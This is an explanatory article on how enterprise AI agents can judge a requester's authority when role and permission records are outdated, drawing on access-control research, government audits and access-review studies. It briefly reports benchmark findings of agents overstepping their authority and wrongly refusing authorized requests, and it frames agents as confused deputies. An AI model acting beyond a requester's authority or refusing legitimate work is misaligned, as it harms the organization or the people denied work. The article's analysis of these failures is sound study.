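# How AI agents should infer their principals' authority from outdated organizational records

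## Authority, permission and what the records say

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to plan a task and carries it out by calling other software. Companies connect these agents to their internal systems. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) describes them looking up customer records, updating accounts, exporting data and starting payments for the people who ask. The agent has to judge whether the person asking is authorized to make the request, mostly from records such as job titles, reporting lines, group memberships and lists of what each account may do. Those records lag behind the facts because people change jobs before anyone updates the files. An agent that relies on them will obey some people whose authority has lapsed and turn away others whose authority is real but unrecorded.

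### Identity, permission and authority

Authentication checks that a person may use the identifier, such as a username, that they present when logging in. Authorization, also called access control, is the decision to let someone use a file, a service or a device. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) warn readers against confusing the two in *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations*, a handbook for US federal agencies. They use "privileges" both for what the rules allow and for the authority behind the rules. Using one word for both is reasonable in a handbook for people who build access systems, because their job is to make the rules match the authority. An agent that uses the system years later cannot assume that they still match, so it needs to distinguish permission from authority. A permission, also called an entitlement, is what a computer system currently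 lets an account do. Authority is the right, under the organization's actual decisions and rules, to have a given thing done.

Authority, permission and records can disagree, as in this invented case. Dana was a company's accounts payable manager, in charge of paying suppliers' invoices, until she moved 90 days ago to procurement, the department that chooses suppliers. The company's rules let the accounts payable manager change suppliers' bank details. They forbid procurement staff from doing so, because someone who both chose suppliers and set their payment details would have a conflict of interest. Dana can still make the change because nobody removed her permission. Omar now has her old job, but the system does not show it yet. Dana and Omar each ask the company's AI agent to change a supplier's bank details.

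Dana and Omar have both logged in under their own names, so authentication doesn't show which of them has the authority. Dana has the permission but not the authority, and Omar's situation is the reverse.

Neither of them need be acting in bad faith. Dana may have had an email from a supplier she dealt with for years, and the new account number in it may be correct. But being right about the number doesn't give her authority over a decision that is no longer hers. Her experience doesn't give her that authority either. Hu and colleagues describe a woman who works as a gate guard for one company during the week and as a shift manager for another at weekends. She has all the training a gate guard needs, but no authority to guard the second company's gate.

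An agent can look up a permission more easily than it can establish authority. Kern's dissertation on identity and access management, *Contributions to Data Quality in IAM* (2026), distinguishes an organization's security policy, which specifies the access people should and should not have, from the machine-readable rules that software evaluates when someone tries to open a file. The rules are supposed to express the policy, but Kern notes that the policy usually does not exist in any structured form. In Omar's case, it might consist of a paragraph in the finance manual and an email from the finance director announcing his appointment, and no access system reads either.

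### Who the agent works for

The principal is the person or organization on whose behalf an agent acts. When a company deploys an agent and an employee gives it an instruction, the company is the principal and the employee is a requester, someone who asks the agent to do something. The supplier file belongs to the company. According to Hu and colleagues, the owners of such things have the authority to decide who may perform which operations on them and in what context. Dana never owned the file. The company gave her the right to change it along with her post, and withdrew that right when it gave the post to Omar.

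Authority of this derived kind has limits. Omar may change a supplier's bank details, and it does not follow that he may raise his own salary or read the personnel files. His authority also lasts only as long as the company leaves him in the post. (The law recognizes other kinds of authority, some of which can outlive the company's decision to end them.)

AI developers describe authority similarly, in slightly different terms. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave. The model's principals include the "operator", the business that deploys it, and the "users" who talk to it. The constitution tells the model to treat an operator's messages like those of a relatively, but not unconditionally, trusted employer. Users can adjust the model's behaviour within the bounds the operator allows, and an operator cannot give users more trust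 than it has itself. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that under OpenAI's Model Spec, developers direct their applications within OpenAI's boundaries and users direct the work subject to those constraints.

In both schemes, authority passes downward, and no level can pass on more than it has. Neither scheme distinguishes Dana from Omar, because both are simply users to the model. The company would have to tell the agent which user may do what, normally through the same records that have Dana and Omar reversed. To keep the levels distinct, it helps to reserve "principal" for their employer and call Dana and Omar "requesters".

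### How decisions become permissions

When Omar takes over accounts payable, his company has to update settings in dozens or hundreds of programs. Granting, reviewing and removing people's permissions is called identity governance. Its simplest tool is a list attached to each file or program, naming the people who may use it. Somebody has to remove names from these lists when circumstances change. Hu and colleagues observe that users accumulate privileges over time if nobody does, which is known as privilege creep.

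In role-based access control, an administrator defines roles, such as "manager" or "analyst", gives each a fixed set of permissions, and assigns people to them. When someone makes a request, the system looks up the person's role and checks whether that role may perform the operation. The result therefore depends on two separate decisions. The owner of a resource decides what a role may do with it, and someone else decides who has the role. In Dana's company, the owner's decision is sound, because the accounts payable manager should be able to change bank details, but the assignment of people to that role is wrong. Roles save a great deal of work, but one financial services company that Kern and colleagues worked with still used 2,385 of them to manage 290,914 permissions for 7,344 users in 662 applications. Nobody can remember all of that, so a wrong assignment can go unnoticed for a long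 time.

Attribute-based access control does not need the advance assignment. The system decides on each request as it arrives, by applying rules to facts about the person, the resource, the operation and the circumstances, such as the time of day. Hu and colleagues give the example of a hospital where a rule lets nurse practitioners in the cardiology department view the records of heart patients. A newly hired nurse practitioner gets access as soon as the staff file shows the job and the department, without anyone changing the rule. If Dana's company had worked this way, correcting two job titles would have ended her permission and started Omar's. But if the staff file still lists Dana as accounts payable manager, every rule that relies on her title produces the wrong result, in every program that uses it. Hu and colleagues mention a partial defence, which is to store a confidence score with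 each attribute, based partly on how fresh the information is and how often someone validates it, and to use that score in the access decision. An agent could also use such a score, where one exists.

### The confused deputy

In computer security, a "confused deputy" is a program that uses its wide powers for someone who lacks them. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics on how people used the programming language in a file in its own directory, so staff let it write to any file there. That directory also held the company's billing records. One day a customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output.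 The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the bills.

Hardy wrote that the compiler, which had no bug in the ordinary sense, "serves two masters", the customer who ran it and the company that licensed it, and could not specify whose authority it was using for which file. Checking file names would not have fixed this, because the directory held other sensitive files and some users might have had the right to write to one of them. The staff added a command that let a program switch between its two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred a design in which a user hands the program a "capability", a token that both identifies a file and carries the permission to write to it. A customer with no right to the billing file would have had no token for it to hand over.

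Zhao and Lin call the enterprise agent a modern instance of the same problem. Such an agent typically has far broader access than any single employee is entitled to, so the fact that it can make a payment tells it nothing about whether this employee may have the payment made. One of their examples is an accounts payable agent that can read the payment policy, check whether a payee has passed verification, open confidential bank records and submit the payment. They also state the agent's problem formally. Let *a* be the operation, *r* the request, *W* the complete state of the world and *P* the organization's rules. Then

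*A*(*a*, *r*, *W*, *P*) = 1 if the operation is authorized, and 0 if it is not.

The agent never sees all of *W*. At time *t* it has only some evidence *E<sub>t</sub>*, made up of the request, its initial instructions and whatever its searches have returned. A second function, *D*(*a*, *r*, *E<sub>t</sub>*), represents what that evidence warrants and takes the value allow, deny or unknown. The operation itself is either authorized or not, so "unknown" means that the agent does not yet have enough evidence to tell and would be acting too early.

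Zhao and Lin treat the company's records as trustworthy, which is sensible for a test that needs a right answer to every question. Under that assumption, an agent that finds the deciding record has found the truth. Without it, *D* and *A* can differ even after a thorough search. An agent that treats the permission list as conclusive answers "allow" for Dana, where *A* is 0, and "deny" for Omar, where *A* is 1. If it treats the list as only suggestive, it has to answer "unknown" much more often, and then it needs another way to decide.

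One natural fix for a confused deputy is to have the agent use only the requester's own permissions, much as Hardy's compiler would have used only the customer's token. This would stop a procurement trainee who has no permission to change bank details from getting the agent to change them. It would not stop Dana, whose own permission is the problem, and it would block Omar. Hardy's design would have worked at Tymshare because the customer's permissions were correct. He had no business writing to the billing file and no permission to do so. A stale record is one that was once right but no longer matches the facts. If the agent relies on such a record, it can do the wrong thing even when it keeps its two masters' permissions separate.

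### Four cases

A system may permit or deny an operation whether or not the person has the authority to perform it. Kern sets out the four combinations in a table that compares the organization's security policy with the access its systems actually grant. Dana and Omar, before and after their moves, provide examples of all four.

| | The person has authority | The person lacks authority |
|---|---|---|
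| **The system permits** | Correct permission: Dana, while she ran accounts payable | Excessive permission: Dana now |
| **The system denies** | Missing permission: Omar now | Correct denial: Omar, before his appointment |

An agent that trusts an excessive permission over-complies, meaning that it carries out a request the requester had no authority to make. If the records lack a permission that the requester should have, an agent that trusts them wrongfully refuses a legitimate request. Kern describes excessive access as a security vulnerability and insufficient access as a disruption to the business. Dana's request could send a supplier's money to an account that nobody with authority has approved, while refusing Omar could leave a supplier unpaid. Distrusting the records can also lead to wrongful refusal, as it would have if an agent had turned Dana away a year ago, when her recorded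 permission was correct. Agents make both errors even in tests where the experimenters have fixed who may do what. They overstepped in 19.2% of the delegated tasks in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), and in *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), models failed 37% of authorized requests on average even when given a list of the user's permissions.

How strongly a permission suggests that someone should have access depends on how common each of the four cases is, and a system can score well overall even when many of the permissions it grants are wrong. Kern measures the quality of a set of permissions by balanced accuracy, the average of two rates: the share of rightful access that the system grants and the share of wrongful access that it withholds. Suppose a company has 1,000 possible pairings of a person with a permission, of which 200 should exist and 800 should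 not, and the system gets 95% of each group right. Its balanced accuracy is 95%, and it grants 190 permissions correctly and 40 wrongly. About 17% of the 230 permissions it grants are therefore excessive (Kern calls this share the false discovery rate), while only 10 of its 770 denials, a little over 1%, are mistaken. These numbers are invented, but wherever people should have access to only a small part of what a company owns, a permission is weaker evidence than a denial, even if the system is equally accurate on both groups.

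That comparison counts entries in a system, but an agent handles requests. Dana has a new job and may not think about supplier bank details for months, so her excess permission may go unused. Omar needs his missing permission to do his work, so he may well make a request that requires it in his first week. Of the denials an agent encounters, probably well over 1% are mistaken.

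## How records of roles and permissions go out of date

An employee's authority changes when they join an organization, move to another job in it or leave. Identity governance practitioners call the procedures for updating the records at those moments the joiner, mover and leaver processes. In each process, a manager makes a decision, the human resources (HR) department records it, and administrators or software then change the permissions. Dana kept her permission because one of these steps failed, and which records end up wrong depends on which step fails.

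### Joining

HR usually creates the first record of a new employee. Administrators or software then set up accounts in the programs the person will use and assign permissions through roles, through groups or individually. Kern expects the records to be in good condition at this point, because the title and department were recorded recently and the person has had no time to accumulate permissions.

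The more likely error is that the record does not yet show a permission someone has been given. *Real Life Challenges in Access-control Management* (Bauer, Cranor and colleagues, 2009) reports on 11 interviews with 13 people who managed access to buildings or files at two universities and three non-profit organizations. In one university department, an administrative assistant handed out swipe cards and noted each one on paper. The person who ran the card system entered each card when time allowed. Until then, a newcomer could have a card from the department that did not open the door.

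Bauer and colleagues traced much of the trouble to a division of labour between "policy makers", who decide who should have access but often cannot see or change the settings, and "policy implementers", who can change the settings but often do not know what they should be. Six interviewees recalled personnel changes that nobody had told them about. One of the universities had partly solved this by linking its swipe-card system to the registrar's records, so that people gained and lost access to communal buildings automatically, but departments still had to manage their own rooms.

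### Changing jobs

After an employee moves, the fields that payroll and accounting depend on tend to be corrected first. Kunz, Puchta and colleagues treat fields such as the cost centre as reliable for this reason in their 2019 study of data quality, which Groll (2025) reprints in *Sustainable Compliance in Identity and Access Management*. Other fields may not change at all. At one company, they found an employee whose city was listed as Singapore, although everyone else listed in the same building had Hamburg as their city. The employee also had two permissions for the Asian region, so the building was the mistake. They suspected that someone had updated the city after a move and forgotten the building.

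When a rule assigns permissions based on a field in a record, they update once that field changes. A permission that somebody granted by hand stays until somebody removes it. Programs outside the central system, including those that departments set up without telling the IT staff, may never get the update.

Missing permissions get much more attention than leftover ones. Omar cannot do his job without his new permission, so he will complain until he gets it. Dana's new manager loses nothing if she keeps her old permission, and her old manager no longer has much reason to think about her. Administrators may also leave it in place to avoid interrupting work. In 2023, Kern and colleagues interviewed specialists at companies with about 50 to 50,000 employees. The specialists all put uninterrupted business first and would often accept excess permissions rather than stop someone from working. One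 said that people who change departments often keep doing some of their old tasks for a while, so the company waits until the handover is over before removing permissions it knows are outdated.

Delaying the removal of old permissions when someone changes roles is sensible, but it makes those permissions hard to interpret. During the handover, the person may still have authority to do the old work. Afterwards they don't, but the permissions look the same until someone remembers to remove them. If nobody does, the next role change adds another set. This buildup is known as privilege creep, and practitioners put the excess at more than a fifth of all permissions. When people leave, somebody eventually closes their accounts, but people who change roles are supposed to keep theirs, so nothing prompts anyone to check for old permissions.

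Audits rarely measure separately how many employees keep old access after changing jobs. One exception is an audit of US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, which found that 17% of employees who transferred within CBP kept access they no longer needed (Jamison 2026, *DHS OIG Finds Deficiencies in CBP’s IT Access Control*). CBP blamed human error and being unable to track access changes accurately over time, according to FedScoop's *CBP begins IT access control overhaul after watchdog finds vulnerabilities*. Bauer and colleagues cite the bank Société Générale, where an employee who moved from monitoring trades to making them kept his old access rights. He used them to trade far beyond the bank's limits, and in 2008 the bank reported a $7.2 billion loss.

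New permissions often need the approval of a formally appointed owner, who may not know what the job requires. Rules that grant permissions based on several facts create another delay, because every fact has to be right. Kern gives the example of a permission for external staff in the IT department, which depends on both the department and the type of employment. If a rule needs three facts and each is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all three will be right for only about 86% of the people who qualify, and the rule will wrongly deny permission to about one in seven.

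Temporary work causes missing permissions too. During one of the 2009 interviews, the interviewee took a call about an employee who was standing in for someone in another department and could not log in to that person's computer. Another administrator set temporary staff's access to stop automatically on an end date, which worked well unless a manager extended somebody's stay and forgot to tell him. He also refused to enter exceptions in his system, so the security guards kept a separate list of people they could let into certain rooms. Anyone who checked only the main system would have concluded that those people were not allowed in.

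### Leaving

Departures provide the best evidence of outdated records, because an auditor can compare a person's last day with the day their access ended. The Virginia Auditor of Public Accounts' *Virginia Alcoholic Beverage Control Authority Report on Audit* (2025) describes how this process works at one state body. A supervisor is supposed to file a payroll notice on the day an employee leaves. HR then enters the date in the state's personnel system, and the authority removes the person's access. The auditors checked 25 former employees. HR had entered the departure date late for 11 of them and entered a date that was off by 30 to 50 days for another four. Six kept their access seven to 26 days too long. The auditors attributed the delays to supervisors filing their notices late.

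With a sample of only 25, the true share of leavers whose access was removed late could be anywhere from about 11% to 43%, even if the auditors drew the sample at random. Results from larger samples elsewhere also vary widely. At CBP, the inspector general found that the agency had not promptly disabled 20% of sampled employee accounts and 15% of contractor accounts. An earlier audit by the same office took a statistical sample of people who had left US Citizenship and Immigration Services in the 2021 fiscal year, and 98 of 297, or 33%, still had network access, HSToday reports. At Immigration and Customs Enforcement the figure was 159 of 190, or 84%, according to Nextgov's *Cracks in ICE’s access controls increase agency cyber risk, watchdog finds* (2023).

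Averaging these rates would be a mistake. The 84% includes anyone who had access after their last day, even briefly, and only 25 of the 190 accounts were known to be open 45 days later. An organization can also fail an audit for delays of two days, because the standards cited in the Massachusetts Comptroller's *Deactivating User Access Within 24 Hours for Terminated, Retiring, and Extended Leave* require removal within 24 hours of a change in status or role.

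For an agent, the share of accounts that are wrong today matters more than the share of departures that someone handled late. Suppose 150 people leave a company in a year and 24% of them keep their access for an average of 16 days. That makes 36 late removals, but fewer than two such accounts are open on a typical day. The share of wrong accounts is much higher where nobody ever closes them. NYPPL's *Audits of the New York State Municipal and School entities listed below* (2026), a law blog's summary of state audits, reports that 296 of the 1,104 enabled nonstudent accounts in the Glen Cove, New York, school district, or 27%, were unneeded in May 2025, and six of those had administrative permissions.

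A person's access may also end in one system but not in another. TheBlaze's *IRS lacks adequate controls to protect sensitive taxpayer info from unauthorized access* quotes a Treasury inspector general's finding about 279 people whom the US tax agency, the IRS, had recorded as having left. All had lost access to its network, but in July 2023 each still had permission to use at least one sensitive system. The City of Las Vegas' *Audit of Human Resources Employee Separation Process* found that the IT department was ending access appropriately, even though slow notices from departments and slow processing in HR had delayed some people's final pay. A late entry in one system is therefore weak evidence of a late entry in another.

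An accurate employment record can still mislead an agent about someone's current authority. *IRS Financial Reporting* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, found that the IRS did not consistently remove access for employees on administrative leave. An agent that checked only whether these people were still employed would not have detected that their access should have been removed.

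### Accounts and files without an owner

An orphaned account is one that no longer belongs to anyone in the organization. Staff sometimes keep these accounts open deliberately. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has software that disables inactive accounts, but its inspector general's office reported that staff had manually re-enabled some departed employees' accounts to preserve their contents. One administrator in the 2009 interviews complained that departments gave newcomers the accounts of people who had left. A newcomer might have been authorized to do the work, but each request would have appeared under the former employee's name.

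An account can also look orphaned when it is not. A 2025 Florida Department of Financial Services review of access to the state's payroll system found six user IDs that reviewers could not match to anyone in the personnel records. They belonged to contractors from a human resources company who supported teams working on refunds and reconciliation. HR often does not keep contractors' records, and those that exist can be inaccurate. The Washington Times (2024) reports that 10% of the 18,454 contractor employees whom the IRS listed as active in April 2023 should have been listed as gone because their contracts had ended.

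Records of file ownership also go out of date. One university administrator in the 2009 study granted access to a folder only at the request of the owner named in the system. Fairly often, that owner had left, so the administrator emailed an administrative assistant he trusted to ask who had taken over, then corrected the record. The successor already had the authority to decide on access before the system listed them as the owner.

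### Wrong titles, departments and locations

Facts recorded about people, such as their title or location, can be wrong from the start. Groll gives the example of a hospital intern whose title is mistakenly recorded as "Nurse", which could give her access to critical patient records. An error can also deny access, as when a rule gives file access to everyone whose location is "Munich" but an employee's record says "MUC". A wrong entry in the manager field can send an approval request to someone who no longer supervises the employee.

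Kunz and colleagues proposed finding such errors in a cycle of four phases:

1. Selection: experts choose the attributes that matter, and software counts how many entries are blank.
2. Assessment: software compares a doubtful attribute with a more reliable one and flags rare combinations. If 98 of the 100 people in a cost centre work at location A and two at location B, it flags the two.
3. Inspection: experts decide which flags are real errors.
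4. Optimization: the people responsible correct the entries and change whatever procedure produced them.

One study looked for suspicious entries in staff records by comparing one field with another, using 2017 data from three companies. At a manufacturer with 19,829 people on file, staff manually maintained the field showing which part of the business each person belonged to. Comparing that field with management level produced 184 suspicious groups of entries, of which experts confirmed 100. Comparing it with people's permissions produced 58, of which experts confirmed 44. The higher confirmation rate in the second comparison may be because the company had just cleaned up those permissions. Together the findings affected 308 people.

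A second company, in a heavily regulated business, had no building on record for 456 of its roughly 5,860 employees. Among the other employees' records, experts judged 409 suspected errors to be false alarms and 123 to be probable errors. The third company, in the car industry, had just added three fields describing people's jobs, which department managers had filled in from a list. Although these entries had hardly had time to go out of date, the researchers found suspicious ones for 304 of about 11,500 accounts, and the company's experts largely confirmed them.

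Excluding blank entries, the method detected errors in the records of about 2% of people at the three companies. The true rates are probably higher, because the method finds only entries that differ from their neighbours. If a whole department kept its old name in the records after a merger, nobody in it would stand out. The method also flags people who really are unusual, such as the head of a department, so an agent that treated every unusual entry as an error would be most suspicious of those with the greatest authority.

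### Rules that no longer fit the company

A reorganization can make an access rule wrong even when every employee's record is accurate. Suppose Dana's company merges accounts payable into a new finance department. A rule that gives access to "accounts payable" now matches nobody, and everyone who pays invoices loses access at once. If an administrator fixes this by changing the rule to "finance", payroll clerks and tax accountants can change suppliers' bank details too.

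The specialists Kern and colleagues interviewed said they most often repaired rules and roles because of changes in company structure, such as department mergers and acquisitions. They seldom made these repairs before a problem arose. They were willing to delete something plainly obsolete, but complicated roles took a lot of effort to change, and they feared making mistakes.

Kern and colleagues used these six interviews and a survey of earlier research to identify five obstacles to keeping permissions accurate. There are too many rules for anyone to keep track of, and in one company a faulty synchronization tool introduced errors that went unnoticed for a while. The necessary knowledge is scattered, since the central team understands the overall structure while department heads know what their people do. Companies are reluctant to remove permissions because they prioritize uninterrupted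 work. Regulations and internal procedures require approvals from owners, who may not understand the change. Finally, poor data about people leads to wrong corrections, or to none if nobody trusts the data. All five problems came up in four of the six interviews. Three of the four researchers worked for Nexis, which sells software for managing permissions and so has an interest in the problem, but the government audits describe similar failures.

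### Permissions that nobody uses

A person who has not used a permission for a year may no longer need it. Kern says the usual way to find excessive permissions is to look for unused ones in access logs, which record who tried to use what and whether the system let them. This method rests on the principle of least privilege, that people should have only the access their work requires. But a permission can be unnecessary and still be authorized, and some permissions are needed only rarely, such as for the annual accounts or when a colleague is ill. The manager of a university laboratory told Bauer and colleagues that he normally let in only a few staff, but would trust many more people to enter during a fire and shut down expensive equipment. He wanted to give them access that worked only in emergencies, so they would not use it in a year without one.

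Regular use does not prove authority either. If Dana had kept changing bank details every week since her move, the logs would make her permission look justified. Kern notes that access logs cannot reveal an excessive permission if its holder uses it. A refused attempt is also ambiguous, since it may come from someone like Omar or from someone with no legitimate reason to try. Many business applications do not keep detailed access logs, though operating systems and databases tend to, and some privacy laws restrict such monitoring.

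### Which way each record errs

Some of these errors favour the requester and some count against them.

| Record | Common fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Permission granted by hand | It outlasts the job | Permits too much |
| No permission for a newcomer, mover or stand-in | The grant has not arrived | Denies too much |
| Permission with an end date | The work continues past the date | Denies too much |
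| Title or department | The old value survives a move | Permits the old job's work and denies the new job's |
| Blank or misspelled field | It matches no rule that grants access | Denies too much |
| Employment status | HR hears late, or the person is on leave | Permits too much |
| Named owner of a file | The owner has left | Denies the successor |
| Rule that names a department | The company has reorganized | Can do either |

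A missing or outdated record can stop a prohibition from being enforced. Dana's company forbids procurement staff to change bank details, but software can enforce that on her only if her record lists her in procurement. A blank or outdated department field would normally deny her access, but here it would keep the software from blocking her. An agent therefore needs to know whether a rule grants or forbids something before it can tell whether a bad entry is likely to give someone too much access or too little.

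A permission is also weak evidence of authority if everybody has it. The CBP audit found that all of the agency's more than 76,000 network users could reach an account powerful enough to change other people's passwords, although no manager had decided that they all should.

Most stale entries belong to people whose circumstances have changed, so an overall error rate can be misleading. Suppose 2% of a company's department entries are wrong, and all the errors concern the 10% of staff who moved in the past year. The entries are then wrong for one in five of the people who moved. An agent that knows when a requester last changed jobs can better judge how far to trust their records. A permission acquired for the present job deserves more trust than one left over from the previous job, and a denial is weaker evidence that the person lacks authority in the first weeks of a new job than it is a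 year later.

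## What a passed access review proves

Permissions go out of date, and regulators expect organizations to check them. In an access review, a manager or system owner confirms or revokes each permission people currently hold. An agent that looks up Dana's permission to change suppliers' bank details may find that somebody approved it in the last quarterly review. How much the agent should rely on that approval depends on what the reviewer saw and did.

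### What the reviewer sees and does

Microsoft's *Review access to groups and applications in access reviews* describes the process in one widely used product. The reviewer follows an emailed link to a list of people with access to a group or application, and selects "Approve", "Deny" or "Don't know" for one or more people at a time. The administrator who set up the review may require a written reason. The reviewer can also click a button to accept the system's recommendations for everyone they have not yet reviewed. The system can recommend denying access to people who have not signed in for 30 days, and to people whose peers do not have the same access.

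Dana could keep her permission through such a review because the reviewer thought about her job and approved it, approved a whole page of names, or accepted a recommendation without reading it. She also keeps it if the reviewer answers "Don't know", although the audit log records that answer. If the reviewer never responds, the result depends on a setting the administrator chose in advance. Her permission looks the same afterwards however she kept it, so an agent would need the log to find out what happened.

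The log can also show decisions that have not yet taken effect. A denial takes effect only when the review period ends or an administrator stops the review, so Dana could keep using a permission that someone has already decided to remove. If two reviewers disagree, the later answer replaces the earlier one, so a final "approved" may have overwritten a denial from someone who knew more.

Omar is not on the list, which includes only people who already have access. *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) defines a review as the removal of a subset of granted permissions, so a review of this kind cannot add any. Kern notes that some organizations also use reviews to look for missing permissions, but this is a secondary goal. Omar's absence from a completed review is therefore no evidence that anyone considered giving him access and decided against it.

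### Why reviewers approve so much

In *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014) interviewed people about access reviews and identified five difficulties: scale, lack of knowledge (which they call technical complexity), frequency, human error and exceptional cases.

Scale is a problem because a large organization may ask hundreds of reviewers to judge hundreds of thousands of permissions. Many of those permissions have names that mean nothing to a department head, and reviewers tend to leave a permission in place when they can't tell what it does. Reviews are also frequent, and they aren't part of a manager's main job. Auditors usually require only one a year, but Baumer and colleagues report that some organizations hold reviews every quarter in case too few managers take part in one of them. People working through long lists by hand make mistakes. Exceptional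 cases can also lead reviewers to revoke too much or too little. For example, someone covering for a colleague on leave may properly hold a permission that looks excessive.

Reviewers also risk more blame by revoking a permission than by approving it. If they revoke one that somebody needs, they alone are to blame, but they share the blame for a wrong approval with everyone who approved the same permission before them.

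Better software helps with some of this. Jaferian and colleagues concluded that a reviewer needs to know about the users, their jobs, their access rights and the history of the access rules, and designed a screen that brings this information together. They compared it with two commercial systems in a study with 340 participants. People worked more efficiently with it in five of seven tasks, but accuracy improved in only one task and got worse in another.

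### What one company's review adds

The best field data come from a 2021 study by Groll and three colleagues at a European company with more than 15,000 employees. In one quarterly campaign, 855 reviewers had to decide on 71,464 permissions, or about 84 each. They kept 93.9%, revoked 1.2% (887 permissions), and left 4.8% undecided.

A low revocation rate does not prove that the reviewers were careless. Earlier quarterly reviews might already have removed most of the unnecessary access, and nobody had a list of correct decisions to check against. The researchers looked instead for approvals that other reviewers would probably not have made. Their software modeled each reviewer from that person's past decisions, then had the models of the other reviewers vote on each decision. Models built from more decisions about similar employees and permissions had more weight. This weighting was necessary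 because nearly all the decisions were approvals, so models of reviewers who knew nothing about a case tended to approve it too.

For one large application with 34,744 approvals, the software flagged 33, and experts at the two companies in the study confirmed that 30 were wrong. The researchers had set a strict threshold to keep the list short, so the 30 errors can't be used to estimate how common wrong approvals were. In one case, a manager had revoked some permissions of two employees who had left in the past month, but a system administrator who did not know they had left approved four of their other permissions in the same campaign. Other reviewers had apparently pressed the wrong button or decided too quickly.

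There are only estimates of the total amount of excess access. Baumer and colleagues asked ten experienced identity management specialists in Germany what share of permissions in medium-sized and large organizations is excessive. The answers averaged 22.8%, with a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points.

Suppose a company has 1,000 permissions and the specialists are right, so that 228 are excessive and 772 are valid, meaning that the holder has the authority behind them. Reviewers revoke 1.2%, or 12. Even if all 12 revocations are correct, the review raises the share of valid permissions only from 77.2% to 78.1% (772 of the remaining 988).

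A likelihood ratio measures how much an approval should change the agent's mind. It is the probability that a valid permission passes the review divided by the probability that an excessive one does. Here all the valid permissions pass, and so do 216 of the 228 excessive ones:

1 ÷ (216 ÷ 228) ≈ 1.06

A ratio of 1 would mean that passing the review provided no evidence. If some of the 12 revocations were mistakes, the ratio would be even closer to 1.

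Baumer (2026), in *From Research to Practice*, also compares the 1.2% with the 22.8% to argue that reviews are inefficient. But the 1.2% was counted at one company, while the 22.8% is the average of ten specialists' estimates for companies in general. Baumer works for the software vendor Nexis. Moving the specialists' estimate up or down by one standard deviation only moves the ratio between 1.04 and 1.08. The ratio would change much more if this company had far less excess than the specialists would expect, as it might after years of quarterly reviews. The table repeats the calculation for two companies with less excess, again assuming that reviewers revoke 1.2% of permissions, always correctly.

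| Excessive before the review | Share of the excess that reviewers remove | Valid before | Valid after | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22.8% | 5% | 77.2% | 78.1% | 1.06 |
| 5% | 24% | 95.0% | 96.2% | 1.32 |
| 2% | 60% | 98.0% | 99.2% | 2.50 |

An approval is better evidence in the cleaner companies, but an agent there needs it less because almost every permission was valid before the review. Passing the review doesn't raise the share of valid permissions by much more than one percentage point in any of the three cases.

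Several approvals in a row do not help much either. Four approvals, each with a ratio of 1.06, would raise the probability from 77.2% to about 81% if they were independent. They usually aren't, since the same manager may approve the same unfamiliar permission every quarter for the same reason.

### An experiment with known answers

Baumer and colleagues also tested how well people review permissions when the correct answers are available. They recruited 102 students at a German university, mostly from business informatics and IT security, to play the head of a marketing department. Each reviewed 160 permissions, 80 legitimate and 80 excessive. The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of three versions of the screen, with either nothing, "approve" or "remove" preselected for every permission.

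The participants did far better than the field figures suggest. On average, they cut the excessive share of the remaining permissions (the false discovery rate) from 50% to 21.6%. They also revoked some legitimate permissions, which raised the false omission rate, the share of ungranted permissions that people should have had, from zero to 2.9%. That rate is low because the ungranted permissions include 232 pairings of a person with a permission that nobody had granted in the first place. The published averages imply that a typical participant revoked about 70 permissions, of which 61 were excessive and nine were legitimate. The marketing staff therefore lost more than a tenth of the permissions they needed.

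| Already selected | Average time | Permissions revoked | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26 minutes | 67.5 | 91.9% |
| "Approve" | 19 minutes | 66.1 | 92.3% |
| "Remove" | 21 minutes | 77.2 | 89.4% |

Balanced accuracy was already 87.2% before the review, so these scores are less impressive than they look. Participants who started with "remove" preselected revoked about ten more permissions each than those who started with nothing selected. Judging by the averages, roughly half of those extra revocations were mistakes, which is no better than choosing at random when half the permissions are excessive. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups in statistical tests, but with 34 people in each, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

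The participants probably did so well because they had a one-page description of the department, with each team's work and some recent history, such as the trainee's move from graphic design to the social media team. Someone who read the page carefully could work out every answer. A real department head rarely has anything like it, because the organization's policy is scattered across manuals, emails and other people's memories.

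The task was also easier because there was only one small department to review, half the permissions were excessive, and no real colleague would be angry about losing access. The experiment cannot separate these advantages from the effect of the description. Even so, participants with nothing selected in advance approved 57.8% of the permissions, although only half were legitimate. The researchers suspect a bias towards leaving things as they are. If so, better information would reduce excessive approvals in real companies but not eliminate them.

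Effort also mattered. One participant approved everything and another removed everything, each keeping the answer already on the screen. The six who finished in six minutes or less had an average balanced accuracy of 77.1%, lower than if they had revoked nothing. Across all participants, taking longer was not associated with better results, but participants' assessments of their own performance matched their accuracy fairly closely.

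### Why a revocation is stronger evidence

Participants in the experiment revoked about 76% of the excessive permissions and 12% of the legitimate ones, so an excessive permission was about 6.6 times as likely to be revoked as a legitimate one. In a company where 22.8% of permissions are excessive, a revocation by such a reviewer would raise the probability that the permission is excessive to about 66%. Based on the field figures, an ordinary approval changes the probability by less than one percentage point.

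Revocations in real companies are probably more reliable than this. Reviewers in the 2021 campaign revoked only about one permission in 80, and someone who goes against the usual answer and risks a complaint is likely to have a definite reason. The manager who revoked the two leavers' access, for example, knew they had left. However, Groll and colleagues checked only suspicious approvals, so the share of the 887 revocations that were correct is unknown.

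Some removals involve no judgement. If the system removes Omar's access because his reviewer was on holiday and did not respond, the removal is not evidence about his authority. The same is true if a reviewer accepts a recommendation to remove everyone who has not signed in for 30 days, since some people need a permission only once a year. An agent should treat such removals as possible mistakes and be more willing to check with someone before it refuses.

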